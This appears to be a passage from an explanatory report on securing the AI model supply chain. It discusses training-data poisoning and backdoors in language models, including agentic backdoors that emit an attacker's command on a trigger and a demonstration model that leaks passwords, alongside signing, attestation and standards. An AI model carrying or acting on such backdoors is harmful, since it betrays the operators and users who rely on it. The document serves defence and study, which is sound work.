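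*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out limits to this result. Writing gibberish is much simpler than stealing data, and the largest model tested was far smaller than today's leading ones. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether the backdoor survives the training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a related experiment, further training on clean data weakened a backdoor.

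Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) did test this in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They trained models with up to 4 billion weights to work as agents that run commands on a computer. A backdoor planted during pretraining survived later training on clean data, and standard tests of the models' abilities did not reveal it. With the more effective of two triggers, the largest model produced the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts for about 93 percent of prompts. These models' training data contained about 100 million tokens of poison, far more than 250 documents would supply. But the attack still sometimes worked with about 500,000 tokens, close to the 420,000 in Souly's 250 documents.

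By contrast, *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) found that clean preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers, disabled a backdoor that researchers had planted during fine-tuning. Whether a backdoor survives therefore seems to depend on how and when the attacker plants it, and developers should not rely on later training to remove it.

Better hardware does not help against a backdoor planted through poisoned training data, because the backdoor is part of the model's weights. The chip processes the weights the same way whether they came from clean or poisoned data. The developer would sign the poisoned model, the server would load exactly the signed files, and the attestation report would correctly show that the files were unchanged. Conversely, a hardware trojan can make a clean model misbehave.

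### Checking one model from its data to its answers

Suppose a developer trains a chatbot that advises patients, and a hospital runs it on rented GPUs. Before training, the developer takes a fingerprint of every document in the dataset. The developer then joins the fingerprints in pairs, takes a fingerprint of each pair and repeats this until only one value is left. For four documents, the result is

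R = H( H(H(d₁) ‖ H(d₂)) ‖ H(H(d₃) ‖ H(d₄)) ).

As in measured boot, H calculates a fingerprint and ‖ joins two values. Changing any document changes R. The developer can prove that one document belongs to a set of a million by revealing about 20 other fingerprints instead of the whole set. R proves that the data has not changed since the developer calculated R, but not that the documents are harmless. If the developer had already collected 250 poisoned documents, R would cover them like any others. Once someone identified the poisoned documents, though, the developer could use the fingerprints to find out which models were trained on them.

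Next, the service that runs the training keeps a signed record of it. SLSA, a framework for documenting how software is built, provides a format for this record. According to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026), an SLSA record identifies the builder, its instructions and settings, and the fingerprints of the components it used. For a model, the record should also include R and a fingerprint of the finished weights. The signature proves that the service reported these inputs and this output, but not that the report was true or the code was safe. Smith and Ingram describe misconfigurations that could have let an attacker create malicious releases of TensorFlow, another AI framework, through its own build system. A record from that system would have been genuine but misleading. Repeating the training would be a stronger check, but it would cost about as much as the original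 run, and rounding differences could still produce different weights.

The developer then signs the model, and the hospital checks the signature when it downloads the files. This proves that the signed files are the ones the developer published, but developers often sign only some of the files. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack that uses unsigned templates, which control how a program presents text to the model. Signing the whole release and checking the signature when the model runs prevents the attack.

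The hospital may also prefer a compressed copy of the model, which needs less memory. Someone other than the developer often makes such copies, so the developer's signature does not cover them. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) examined 198 of the most-downloaded collections of compressed models on Hugging Face. None recorded enough information for an outsider to repeat the compression and be sure of getting an identical file. The main gap was the software environment, which matters because small differences in rounding change the result. When Liu and Tsai supplied two missing settings for four of the collections, they recreated seven of eight files exactly.

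Even an exact match proves only that the model was compressed as claimed. Smith and Ingram cite research in which compression itself activates a model's harmful behaviour. Repeating the compression would reproduce the harmful copy, so the check would pass.

When the hospital's server starts, secure boot shows that the firmware came from its maker, but not that it is free of flaws. The developer's key server then checks the attestation reports from the CPU and GPU before it releases the key to the encrypted weights. This check proves that the expected software started in the right place, unless someone has stolen a signing key, as the TEE.fail researchers did. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a standard that the company OPAQUE has proposed for this step. The public demonstration uses synthetic evidence instead of reports from real chips.

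While the chatbot is running, the hospital can compare the weights in GPU memory with their expected fingerprint. A match proves that those weights were correct at that moment, but not that the chip's arithmetic was. To test the arithmetic, the hospital can repeat some questions on a separate machine and compare the scores the model gives to possible answers. If an attacker alters a fraction f of answers at random, repeating n of them catches at least one with probability

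1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

If an attacker alters 1 percent of a machine's answers, repeating 100 queries on a second machine gives a 63 percent chance of noticing, and repeating 500 gives more than 99 percent. This would reveal tampering with one machine but not a poisoned model, which gives the same bad answer on both.

All of these records have to refer to the same model, so the training record needs the fingerprints of both the data and the weights, and the start-up report needs the fingerprint of the weights the server loaded. Otherwise, each record could be genuine but describe a different model, as with the borrowed GPU report in TEE.fail. Even a complete set of records does not show that the chatbot gives good advice, so the hospital still has to test what it tells people with chest pain.

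### Standards and rules, and how many people follow them

A software bill of materials lists the components of a program. When someone discovers a flaw in a library, an operator with such a list can quickly find the affected machines. CISA published a framework for similar lists of hardware components in 2023. The widely used formats CycloneDX and SPDX now also cover AI models and datasets. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) notes that these lists show what a product contains but do not prove which distributor it came from.

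Few developers supply the information that a list for an AI model would need. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) found that only 7.1 percent of 1.92 million models on Hugging Face declared their training datasets. About 30 percent named the model they were adapted from, though models trained from scratch have no such model to name.

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, released the first stable version of its model-signing software in April 2025. NVIDIA uses the OpenSSF format to sign the models in its catalogue. But *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) reports that operators still have to set up signature checks by hand for the models their servers download. Of the model-sharing sites compared in *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025), only Hugging Face had active, documented security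 measures, including malware scans.

In May 2025 the NSA, CISA and the FBI, with partner agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, published guidance on securing the data used in AI systems. It recommends tracking where data comes from, using fingerprints and signatures to detect changes, and looking for anomalies that might indicate poisoning. The guidance is voluntary, and anomaly checks may miss poisoned documents that read like ordinary prose.

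A 2024 report by RAND, an American research organisation, concentrated on theft. It identified 38 ways to steal model weights and defined five security levels. A company at the lowest level can stop amateurs, one at the third can usually stop criminal gangs and dishonest employees, and one at the fifth can resist the most capable states even when they make the theft a top priority. Google DeepMind's 2025 safety framework uses these levels in its security recommendations. A customer could learn little about poisoning from the levels, because a company can guard its weights perfectly after training them on bad data.

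European rules go further because some of them are compulsory. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have defences against data poisoning and other attacks. It also requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to protect both the models and the physical infrastructure they run on. The duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. Those for high-risk systems were due a year later, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them. Under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, makers of most digital products will need a software bill of materials from December 2027. Britain has a voluntary code of practice, published in January 2025, under which developers should document their data and publish fingerprints of the model components they release. ETSI, a European standards body, turned the code into a technical specification in April 2025.

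In October 2026 Microsoft and NVIDIA published joint guidance for companies that run open-weight models. Markovic (2026), in *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*, quotes its advice to "establish provenance before behavior", which means that a company should first confirm that it has the file the developer published, then test what the model does. If a model has no signature, the company should record the model's integrity as an open risk. This order is sensible because tests can easily miss a backdoor whose trigger the testers don't know. Markovic describes a demonstration in which the security company ProjectDiscovery hid a backdoor in a small open model, which revealed a project's passwords when it encountered the trigger. But a signature helps only if the company has reason to trust the signer, because anyone can sign a backdoored model of their own.

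### Objections to joint security

Critics can reasonably object to the burden of these checks, which varies enormously. At 2 gigabytes a second, a server needs just over three minutes to fingerprint a 400-gigabyte model, and it can do this once each time it loads the model. Protecting an accelerator's memory is a much heavier burden. In simulations, Xuan and colleagues' design ran 12.3 percent faster than the best earlier ones, which gives an idea of how much speed such protection can take away. Photographing a chip's circuits destroys the chip. A hospital might reasonably fingerprint its models and leave photographing chips to governments.

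The known number of malicious models also seems too small to justify a large expense. *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (2026) tested 77,974 models from Hugging Face and flagged 23 as suspicious, or about one in 3,400. This figure probably understates the danger, because the paper's tool observes what a model file does when it runs, and a backdoor in the weights may do nothing unusual until its trigger appears. Still, the low rate suggests that most companies face a greater risk from ordinary software flaws than from sabotaged models.

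Joint security could also give a few companies a great deal of power. A customer who requires attestation has to rely on keys that Intel, AMD or NVIDIA controls, and one stolen or misused key can affect many customers. A rule that weights may run only on approved hardware could shut out smaller chipmakers. Public logs reduce some of the risk from stolen or misused keys. Sigstore, a free signing service, records each signature in a log that anyone can inspect, so a developer can notice if someone else signs a model in the developer's name. A customer can also require signatures from two independent organisations. Neither measure fully removes the dependence on hardware manufacturers, since only the manufacturer can certify the key it put into a chip at the factory.

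Some critics expect the result to be paperwork that nobody checks. In January 2026 the US Office of Management and Budget withdrew a requirement for federal software suppliers to attest to secure development practices, which it considered burdensome. The criticism applies to much of current practice with AI models, since a signature does nothing if the server that loads the model doesn't check it. The best remedy is for servers to automatically reject any model without a valid signature.

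The history of ordinary software suggests that records can develop into checks that outsiders can carry out. Debian, a free operating system, regularly tests its packages by building each one twice under deliberately different conditions. After a decade of work, over 96 percent of the packages in one version gave identical results, according to Liu and Tsai, so an outsider can rebuild such a package and compare it with the published one. Liu and Tsai also found a setting, not used by default in the compression program, that made compressed models identical on every platform they tested, with almost no loss of quality.

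A harder objection is that money does more good when spent on the weakest layer. Suppose a system has six layers, the failure of any one is enough for an attacker, and the layers fail independently. If five have a 99 percent chance of resisting attack and one has an 80 percent chance, the whole system's chance is

0.99⁵ × 0.80 ≈ 0.76.

Raising the five strong layers to 99.9 percent increases this to only 0.80, while raising the weak one to 90 percent increases it to 0.86. Software is probably the weakest layer for most operators. Container escapes were much easier than Rowhammer, and *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026) cites research showing that software projects built on language models often use packages with known flaws.

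The calculation supports fixing software first, but the other layers still matter. Nobody knows the true probabilities, and the layers are not independent, because an attacker who controls the host can also falsify checks that run on it. The weakest layer also changes as operators fix it and attackers look elsewhere. The hospital should start with installing updates and checking signatures, then consider confidential computing, and only then search for hardware trojans. A laboratory that expects a foreign state to target its weights has good reason to pay for all of these. Spending more on chips won't repair poisoned training data for either of them, so whoever trains the model has to screen the data before training starts.
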